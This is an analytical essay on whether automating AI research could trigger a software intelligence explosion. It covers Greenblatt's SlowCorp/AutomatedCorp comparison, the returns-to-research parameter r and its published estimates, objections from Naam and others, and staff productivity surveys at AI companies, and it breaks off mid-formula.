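The share of work that AI can speed up changes as AI improves, so Owen's interviews are now useful mainly as a record of which tasks researchers in August 2024 considered easier or harder to automate. They thought writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs would be easier to automate than choosing research directions and interpreting results, which require deep reasoning in new situations. Planning experiments in detail, organizing training across many chips, and performance engineering (making an existing system run more efficiently) fell in between.

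The participants disagreed about how far automation would go in five years. Two expected AI agents to implement whole experiments from a description in plain language, which might automate at least half of their current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected a modest effect at most, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

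The optimists have turned out to be closer. Performance engineering, where the 2024 group was unsure, may even have become one of AI's best subjects. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The size of these gains depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so nobody should expect real training runs to go 52 times as fast.)

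Some of the doubts participants raised in 2024 have proved more accurate than the forecasts. Four worried that someone would have to check an unreliable AI's work, which could use up the time saved. This is roughly what happened with code review. Two thought researchers need to know the details of their own implementations, and one of them thought writing the code yourself is part of doing good research on something new. If they are right, a lab could use AI to finish its experiments faster but understand them less well. Three also pointed out that AIs doing research might need a lot of computing power, which the lab could otherwise use for experiments or larger models.

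*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) has more recent evidence from 25 interviews in August and September 2025. The researchers interviewed broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting with AI development to doing it autonomously, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the frontier labs. This split is hard to interpret, because lab staff see unpublished results but also work for companies that have bet heavily on rapid progress.

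### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

To use Amdahl's law, somebody has to fill in the number of fixed days, which is guesswork for a fully automated company that doesn't exist yet. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, avoid the problem by comparing whole companies. The argument is mainly that of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. It involves three imaginary companies with equal amounts of total computing power and very different amounts of labour:

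| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a frontier company | Like a frontier company after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

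NormalCorp represents a frontier AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. It runs 200,000 copies of the AI, each working 50 times as fast as a person, so one calendar year contains 50 years of working time. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in that speedup. AutomatedCorp would have 10 million chips for one calendar year, but the table spreads them over 50 years to show how little computing power is available for each year of working time.

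Greenblatt guesses that SlowCorp's 800 ordinary researchers, even with 500 million chips, could improve algorithms in a week by no more than NormalCorp would in about a tenth of a year. If so, NormalCorp's advantages in time and staff make it at least ten times as productive over the whole period. AutomatedCorp's advantages over NormalCorp are at least as large, so it should make algorithmic progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times as fast.

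Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do research much more slowly than today's labs, but that AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster, has to explain why today's labs happen to be at the point where losing labour slows research a lot and gaining it hardly helps.

The estimate of 20 allows for a large slowdown from limited computing power. Greenblatt cut SlowCorp's staff by a factor of only five but multiplied AutomatedCorp's by 50, because extra workers get in each other's way. This is roughly like raising the first factor to the power of 0.7 and the second to the power of 0.3, and each gives about three. With 50 times as much serial time, that makes about 150 times as much effective labour, not counting its better quality. Greenblatt expects this to produce only 20 times the progress.

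### Reasons the two steps might differ

Greenblatt considers several ways in which the step up to AutomatedCorp could be worth less than the step up from SlowCorp.

People take time to get started and to switch between tasks, so a year may be worth more than 52 separate weeks. Giving SlowCorp two weeks instead of one could compensate for this. Fifty years might also be worth more than 50 separate years for the same reason, but Greenblatt accepts that the one-week limit is probably harsher.

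Staff quality also changes asymmetrically, since SlowCorp loses its best people while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of its best. A few brilliant researchers may be essential, and the next thousand may add little. A more symmetrical comparison would make all of AutomatedCorp's staff better than any human by a similar margin, but Greenblatt wanted to stay within the human range.

Companies may also have found a good balance between labour and computing power, and moving away from it in either direction could hurt. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the water doesn't help much. Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model, and research kept benefiting. Companies also can't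 simply pay for much faster or much better employees, so the present amount of labour isn't necessarily ideal.

Finally, labs might already be getting nearly everything they can out of their chips. Greenblatt responds by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and whose researchers are only as good as the median human researcher. To them, an ordinary human lab would look much like AutomatedCorp. They could argue just as confidently that faster researchers wouldn't help, and they'd be wrong. There must be some limit to what better thinking can achieve with a given number of chips, but Greenblatt sees no particular reason to think labs are close to it.

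The alien story is a good reply to someone who has no evidence about where that limit is. It would no longer be convincing if a lab measured little effect from adding research labour while computing power stayed fixed.

### Objections from readers

In the comments on *Slow corporations*, one reader objected that research is limited by the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, rather than by total computing power. That number hasn't risen ten-million-fold, because the largest models have grown too. The reader doubted that developers could have invented reasoning models or tool use by running huge numbers of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model that was probably too weak to show any effect.

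Greenblatt replied, with low confidence, that this would require lessons from small experiments to stop carrying over to large models, or at least to become much less useful very quickly. AutomatedCorp could also optimize for training runs of about 10²⁵ operations, perhaps a thousand times smaller than it could otherwise run, which would let it run many experiments near that scale. It would give up a bit over four years' worth of algorithmic progress. Making that up would take about ten weeks at 20 times the normal pace, but 16 months at three times. The reader agreed that the strategy was plausible.

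Another commenter guessed that developers usually test a new method within a factor of 100 of its final scale before relying on it, because many ideas that improve small models don't help large ones or make them worse. Greenblatt pointed out that a strong version of this view implies that none of the algorithmic progress so far would matter for much larger future models. But nearly all large language models still use the transformer, a model design from 2017. Probably, old gains last but testing new ones takes more and more compute.

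Another objection is that much of SlowCorp's failure would come from using methods developed for a different ratio of labour to computing power. It has 625,000 chips per researcher but doesn't know how to use them, and it can't do a normal training run because that takes longer than a week. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp that had always had this ratio and had developed one-day training runs and automatic tuning long ago. That company would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter had no idea by how much. Greenblatt's point about the huge growth in computing power only partly answers this objection, because that growth was gradual and labs had years to adjust.

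This seems the most damaging objection to the estimate of ten, since the argument depends on a clear intuition about SlowCorp and the fairer version doesn't give us one. But the objection isn't evidence for a low number, because AutomatedCorp would have 50 years of working time to adapt to its own odd ratio and might suffer much less from the change than SlowCorp does.

Adding more researchers or chips generally speeds up research less than proportionally. Greenblatt assumes that 50 times as many researchers are worth only about three times as much, and that the copies think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas. If 200,000 copies have the same blind spots, they may be worth less than that. A reader noted that ten times as many chips don't generally make a training run ten times as fast, because moving data becomes the limit. Greenblatt suggests ignoring this and imagining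 that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times faster. That keeps the comparison between the companies fair, but a real automated lab would still have to wait for its training runs.

### What the thought experiment leaves out

Greenblatt's figures describe a company that has fully automated its research, and the forecasts based on them assume that the company proceeds at full speed without outside obstacles. They include almost none of the human delay in the 100-day example. One can account for that delay by calculating how many days of fixed delay a twentyfold speed-up would allow.

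The whole cycle would have to take five days. Researchers working 50 times as fast would need about two days to do 97 days' worth of work, which leaves three fixed days for all the computing and approvals. If better-chosen experiments also made each cycle four times as productive, the cycles would only have to be five times as fast, leaving room for about 18 fixed days. That still isn't enough for the 20 days of computing in the example, let alone another 20 of waiting for people.

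So the estimates of 2.5 and 20 times don't really contradict each other. The lower one is the most a company could gain by adding AI to its existing procedures, and the higher one is a guess about a company that has replaced them. A leading company that has replaced only some of its procedures could fall anywhere in that range, depending on how many approvals it keeps and how well it can do without long experiments.

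### The objection that science doesn't run in days

An older objection is to Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would last days or less. One critic of *Superintelligence* called this absurd, because scientific and engineering projects don't work on such timescales and nothing like it has happened before. The critic argued that getting the parts of a complex system to work together takes a lot of trial and error, and that many algorithms don't run much faster on more chips. The critic also accused Bostrom of circular reasoning. For instance, in one of Bostrom's scenarios an AI takes off because one critical component improves very quickly, which assumes the speed the scenario is supposed to explain.

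The critic conceded that minds running on computers at many times human speed might change this to some degree, but expected that only human-level thinking would be available when AI first reached the human level. That doesn't follow, because human-level AI can work day and night in a great many copies, and today's AI is already faster than people at some research tasks. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to trace the cause to one obscure setting, a task that would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic chose that example to make a point, and one example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the old timescales can be shortened.

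The critic and Greenblatt start from a similar intuition, that a lab can't get much done in a week, but they disagree about why. AI that fits 50 years of thought into one year should help enormously if researchers don't have enough time to think, but much less if the experiments take months. Both explanations are partly true. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers and computing power each limit how useful the other can be.

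Because computing takes time, the objection is fairly strong against a takeoff of days but much weaker against one of months. Suppose takeoff requires ten research cycles in a row. They would take about 15 months at 46 days each, or 50 days at five days each. Bostrom would call the first moderate, and the second would be at the short end of moderate or just below it. To finish in a few days, the AI would have to make most of its gains without any large training run, since one can currently take three months.

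### Signs that the estimate has gone wrong

People often mistake coding speed for research speed. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive, and research as a whole would speed up less because it also depends on computing power. Some of the extra code may be wordier than what people used to write, and some may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. A better measure of research speed would be how many days it takes to get from an idea to a result that the lab trusts. If a claimed speed-up hasn't shortened that interval, most of the time saved has probably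 gone into waiting or into work of little value.

The opposite error is to treat today's fixed steps as permanent. Kwa's analysis provides a check on this. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If AI doesn't speed up the other work, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, but it actually increased eightfold. So unless the extra code is nearly all padding, the proportions can't be fixed, and researchers must have used the extra code in place of other work or alongside it.

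Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's findings on obstacles to further progress at Anthropic. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would be a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident in that assessment. That list doesn't include human review and approval, the delays that a company can remove most quickly because it can change who signs off on an experiment without building anything. Anyone who estimates the same number of waiting days for 2024 and 2027 should therefore explain why the company would have kept them.

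## Working out whether faster research feeds on itself

Greenblatt's best guess is that a fully automated company would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast, assuming the quality of its AI researchers stays fixed. But those researchers would be improving AI, so the company would soon have better or cheaper ones, who could make the next improvements faster. Improvements also get harder to find, which slows progress. If the extra research effort outweighs the extra difficulty, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better software, without growth in computing hardware.

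Most analyses start with software because its feedback is quick, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues point out.

### The simplest model

Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much AI research labour a company gets out of each chip. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good researchers. Let *X* be the total research effort that has ever gone into the software. The model's first assumption is that

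*A* = *X*^*r*

where *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. At *r* = 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient. At *r* = 0.5, it makes the software only about 1.4 times as efficient.

The second assumption is that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the effort going in each month is proportional to *A*. The time between doublings then follows in four steps:

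1. To double *A*, the company has to multiply *X* by 2^(1/*r*). That means doubling it at *r* = 1, but multiplying it by about 2.7 at *r* = 0.7.
2. Each doubling starts from an *X* that is larger by the same factor, so it also takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the doubling before.
3. The workforce is twice as large as it was at the same point in the previous doubling.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

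Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because that factor is then below 1, whereas each doubling takes longer than the last if *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and shows five doublings, which together make the software 32 times as efficient.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
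| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 months | 59 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.5 months | 17 months |

Full automation of research doesn't guarantee an explosion, because at *r* = 0.7 progress slows down even when AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, says people often confuse full automation with an explosion. The economists prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

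Fast progress doesn't show that *r* is above 1, either. All four cases begin with the same six-month doubling, and the second doubling at *r* = 1.2 is less than three weeks shorter than at *r* = 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When this number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. A developer could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress rapidly without ever reaching it.

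### Delays that don't shrink

At *r* = 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into less than 21 months, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since there is probably some upper limit to how good the software can get. It is therefore more useful to ask what would stop the acceleration, and when.

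If training runs or human approvals prevent any doubling from taking less than three months, the five doublings at *r* = 2 take 6, 4.2, 3, 3 and 3 months, or about 19 months instead of 17. The limit matters more over ten doublings, which take 34 months instead of 20. Progress stops accelerating after the third doubling and settles at four doublings a year, so the software still becomes 16 times as efficient every year. The limit rules out a runaway in the mathematical sense, but most people would still find the result alarming.

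Another possible limit is the generation time, Ord's key quantity, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better system it helps build. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined that AI systems running on ordinary computers had taken over the research into making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the second would take one, the third half a year, and the systems would reach infinite speed after four years. This requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. Ord proves that any minimum generation time, however short, makes a singularity impossible, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

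But a minimum generation time doesn't set a minimum doubling time, because one generation can bring more than one doubling. Suppose again that *r* = 2 and the starting pace is the same, but the company deploys its improvements only once every three months. Progress over the first few cycles is slower than in the continuous case, since researchers have to wait to benefit from their own work, and the first five doublings take about two years. The gains per cycle then grow quickly. The ninth cycle multiplies the software's efficiency by almost six, and the tenth multiplies it by another 18. After 30 months the software is about 9,000 times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 400 times if each doubling had to take at least three months.

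So "training takes three months" could mean either a steady 16-fold gain a year or something far faster. Which one is realistic depends on how much one training run can improve a model after an enormous amount of research, and there is hardly any evidence on that. Ord thinks this kind of feedback by default produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity.

(Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for the power of *A* in an equation for how fast *A* grows. In the simple model that power is 2 − 1/*r*, so it passes 1 exactly when the *r* used here does.)

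### Published estimates of *r*

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, though these rates are hard to measure. Suppose a field's software doubles in efficiency every eight months while its research effort doubles every twelve. In two years, efficiency doubles three times and effort twice, so *r* is 1.5.

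Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compared software progress with growth in research effort in several areas of machine learning and computer science. It measured effort by the number of human researchers in each field, and found that software has probably been improving faster than effort has been growing. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had studied computer chess in 2024. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) called their study the most detailed so far of the returns to software research, and described the evidence for explosive growth as inconclusive.

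Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made further estimates by counting the papers published each year in a field. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the main results side by side, along with one by Davidson and Tom Houlden:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
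| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Taken at face value, the table suggests that self-sustaining acceleration is somewhat more likely than not once AI does all the research.

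The data behind it are poor, as Ho and Whitfill stress. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas that came from elsewhere. For example, language models commonly use "residual connections", a design feature heavily inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only the effort inside AI companies also misses what they learn from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of *r*. On the output side, researchers have only an average rate of software progress, so they have to assume the rate was constant. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have made that assumption false.

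The estimate of *r* depends heavily on the choice of data. In a second calculation, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 instead of papers, with about two-thirds of the weight on computing. Effort measured that way grew quickly, and *r* for language models was about 0.96, roughly half the value from counting papers.

Even a perfect estimate of *r* from historical data might not apply to an explosion. The economist Charles Jones designed the underlying model for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but an automated lab's research labour could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The model has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. That can't be right, because researchers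 often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

The biggest dispute is about experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas rather than to train or serve the final model. Researchers need chips to run these tests, but in the simple model, research effort grows with the number of AI researchers even though the number of chips stays the same.

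Suppose a company has enough compute for experiments each year to do five training runs as large as its biggest. If a convincing test needs a hundredth of such a run, the company can do 500 tests a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or a billion. More and better researchers could choose those tests more wisely, but at some point that would stop helping. If a test needs only a hundred-thousandth of such a run, the company can do 500,000 tests a year, and the extra researchers have far more experiments to run.

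Greenblatt and several readers disagreed about how large experiments must be to be useful, and they did not settle the question. The statistical evidence depends on the same question. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, whose limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Without that requirement, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips much more easily. Tadepalli describes the resulting estimates as ranging from no substitution between researchers and chips to fairly easy substitution, so they rule out few of the positions people hold.

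Ho and Whitfill also work out an intermediate case. Let *s* be the percentage by which research effort rises when AI labour rises by 1%, with everything else fixed. Progress accelerates only when *r* × *s* is above 1. In the simple model *s* is 1. But Ho and Whitfill guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing and one-third on people. In a competitive market those shares should roughly match what each input contributes, so *s* would be about a third. Doubling the AI workforce would then raise research effort by only 26%. For language models, where *r* is estimated at 1.89, *r* × *s* would be 0.63, and it would also be below 1 for all their other estimates.

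This is probably the most serious problem with the case for a software intelligence explosion, since one plausible adjustment reverses the answer. But the adjustment is uncertain. It uses a spending pattern from a period when researchers were human and scarce, and a company with nearly free research labour might learn to get by on much smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues note that more research might produce better ways of extrapolating from small experiments. METR found no clear computing bottleneck at Anthropic, but that doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic keeps adding chips and the dispute is about what would happen without new ones.

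Experiments could narrow the range of estimates. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, but only a few companies can afford to run that test at the frontier.

### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

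In the simple model, a better AI is equivalent to a larger number of older AIs. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That seems wrong for any number of students.

Tadepalli's own model therefore treats two kinds of progress separately:

- Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all.
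- Efficiency is how much research output a unit of computing power produces on the tasks AI can already do. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

A software intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do the rest, much as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips have to be spread across all of them. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because without them the number of automated researchers never rises.

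Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed standard of work has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the research staff of frontier labs has been growing by a factor of about 2.4. That gives an *r* of 1.07, only just above 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging from how task lengths are distributed, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people had to do half of all research today, one doubling would cut their share to 20% and a second would cut it to 8%. Some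 of the growth in time horizons comes from larger training runs, which an explosion on fixed hardware wouldn't have, so Tadepalli counts only 46% of the growth as software progress. Even so, the return for capability is 3.45, far above the threshold.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations at random from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
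| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability that an explosion will happen. The model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments and training. Those omissions probably make an explosion look easier than it is.

A more dependable result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two, which held in 80% of draws. This is somewhat surprising, because much of the public argument is about which tasks AI can't do yet. The speed of efficiency progress also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements would help a lot.

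Separating the two still ignores the possibility that new AI systems will be better thinkers than any person. An AI that understood everything on the internet might find easy discoveries that every human researcher had missed, and an *r* estimated from human research wouldn't account for that. Modellers can convert quality into an equivalent number of researchers, for example by assuming that a somewhat better researcher is worth three ordinary ones, that a researcher better again by the same amount is worth nine, and so on. But the first ratio comes from comparing people, and the later ones apply to researchers well beyond any person. Ord calls an explosion in efficiency alone a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower limit, since AI systems could always choose to work on becoming more intelligent as well.

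### The size and speed of an explosion

Whether *r* is above 1 determines whether the doublings get shorter, but not how long the first one takes or when they stop.

According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson at Forethought estimated in March 2025 that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly as many as ten. The number of AI models a given set of chips can run has recently been growing more than threefold a year. At exactly threefold a year, three years of progress would turn ten million AI workers into 270 million on the same hardware.

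That is nearly five doublings. To fit five into a year, the first would have to take about three months at *r* = 1.2, or a little over four months at *r* = 2. At the recent pace, one doubling takes seven to eight months. So even with strong feedback, much of the gain would have to come from the jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if AI does all the research, *r* stays between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck appears. In the simple model, if the first doubling takes six months, a tenfold increase takes about 19 months at *r* = 1.9 and just over four years at *r* = 1.2. One likely reason for the difference is that Chan and colleagues assume a stronger effect from adding researchers.

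The initial jump also matters if *r* is below 1. Suppose automation immediately makes progress 20 times as fast, as Greenblatt guesses, so that the first doubling takes less than two weeks instead of seven or eight months:

| | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 | 1.5 months | 2.4 months |
| *r* = 0.7 | 3.7 months | 20 months |
| Either value, with no doubling under three months | 15 months | At least 30 months |

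At *r* = 0.7, progress slows from the start, yet the software becomes 32 times as efficient in under four months. The slowdown might make little difference to a rival six months behind. Over a few doublings, the size of the initial jump and the length of any fixed delays can matter more than whether *r* is above 1. A few doublings are enough for the runaway claim to hold if they put the leader out of reach.

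### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam argued in detail against a runaway in a September 2026 guest post on the economics writer Noah Smith's blog. Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly and eventually to improve itself without help, but estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

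Much of the argument is about how little extra research companies get from using more AI. OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. In OpenAI's internal research, its models succeeded without human help 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, whereas the comparable figure for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark is three hours. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also doubtful, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith's own summary of the debate. They find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

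In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam also questions whether a company could speed up research simply by running more AI researchers. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks experiments with large teams of AI agents suggest much smaller gains. More agents solve many separate problems faster, but on harder problems each tenfold increase in their number may bring only the same small gain as the last, or less, which would be too little to sustain the loop.

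The published estimates of *r* suggest a fairly strong reply. Naam's figure puts today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is just enough to sustain it. That is far below every central estimate of *r*. It is still below the lowest of them, the estimate for chess, even when that estimate is divided by three to account for experiment compute. Since *r* already includes the growing difficulty of research, difficulty alone can't easily explain a number that low. The rest has to come from *s*, because more AI adds little to research effort today while the supply of people and chips still limits that effort.

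If so, the loop could get much stronger without any change in *r*. At *r* = 1.2 and *s* = 0.15, *r* × *s* is 0.18, which is in Naam's range. If AI took over nearly all the work and *s* rose to 0.9, *r* × *s* would be 1.08, and the loop would sustain itself. Naam answers that diminishing returns don't disappear when AI becomes fully autonomous. That's true, and no amount of automation would make the loop sustain itself if *r* is really 0.83 or a shortage of chips keeps *s* at a third. But a weak loop in 2026 is not good evidence that either of those conditions holds.

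The results with teams of agents are also less decisive than they look, because an automated lab would have faster researchers as well as more of them. According to Smith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that an AI researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. One fast researcher wouldn't duplicate its own work as 50 parallel ones might, though it would still have to wait for experiments.

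Naam is probably right that the loop doesn't sustain itself yet. Chan and colleagues agree, but think newer systems are likely approaching the point where it does. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* review the bottlenecks that could cut an acceleration short, including data, experiments and computing power. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain link in their model is how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress, which is also what Naam and the optimists disagree about most.

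### Mistakes in using *r*

Most estimates of *r* describe what would happen once AI does all the research, and they are easy to apply too early. In Anthropic's figures for August 2026, AI leads about a quarter of the work and does none of it fully autonomously. Suppose *r* is 1.2 but *s* is only 0.5. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 50 months, each longer than the last, instead of the 24 months they would take if *s* were 1. A forecast that would stay the same if every human researcher stopped work tomorrow makes this mistake, because it assumes full automation from the start.

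Reading *r* from one narrow field is just as risky. With the central estimate for chess, five doublings take 41 months and progress slows down. With the estimate for language models based on papers, they take 17 months and progress accelerates. A forecaster who gets opposite conclusions from two reasonable fields has learned little about AI research in general. Trying a second measure in the same field is also a useful check, since the estimate of *r* for language models based on OpenAI's staff and computing power was half the one based on papers.

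Returns may also differ between the subjects an AI is learning. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This works because a computer can check the answers quickly. An *r* measured on code could be much too high for biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

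## Checking the estimates against measurements inside AI companies

Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how much research a company would do if AI replaced its researchers. Nobody can observe that yet, but people have begun to measure how much AI speeds up research today. They often report a pace multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress is than in a stated earlier period. A developer that now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two has a pace multiplier of 2.

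Companies also estimate how much faster their research goes than it would without AI. This can differ from the pace multiplier, which compares their current pace with their old one. Suppose research has become harder, so that a company would progress at 0.8 times its old rate without AI but progresses at 1.9 times its old rate with AI. Its pace multiplier is 1.9, but AI has made its research about 2.4 times as fast. Extra hiring could have the opposite effect, making the pace multiplier larger than the speedup from AI.

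### What staff report about their own speed

The easiest way to measure the effect of AI is to ask the people who use it, and their estimates have risen quickly. Kwa notes that the median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 survey was that AI had multiplied a person's output by four. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that by October, staff put the multiplier for the company's best internal model at about 12. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

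People elsewhere gave lower numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

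There are good reasons to discount all of these figures. The October number comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, it also objected to the size of the staff survey and the wording and coarseness of its questions.

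The meaning of "four times as productive" is unclear. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives one natural reading, in which Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one where its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

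Counting work that nobody would have done by hand can inflate the estimated speed-up. If AI makes a chart in ten minutes that would otherwise have taken a day, the speed-up on that task is nearly 50-fold. But if the chart was worth only half an hour of the researcher's time, the real gain is 20 minutes.

### Thomas Kwa's inference from code output

Code output is easier to measure than productivity. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report attributes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases to Claude, according to Benzinga (2026). That share is weak evidence of how much faster people work, because directing and checking the AI might take a person as long as writing the code would have. The amount of code per person is more informative, and Kwa uses its eightfold increase at Anthropic to estimate how much more research each person does.

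The simplest version of the calculation assumes that

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

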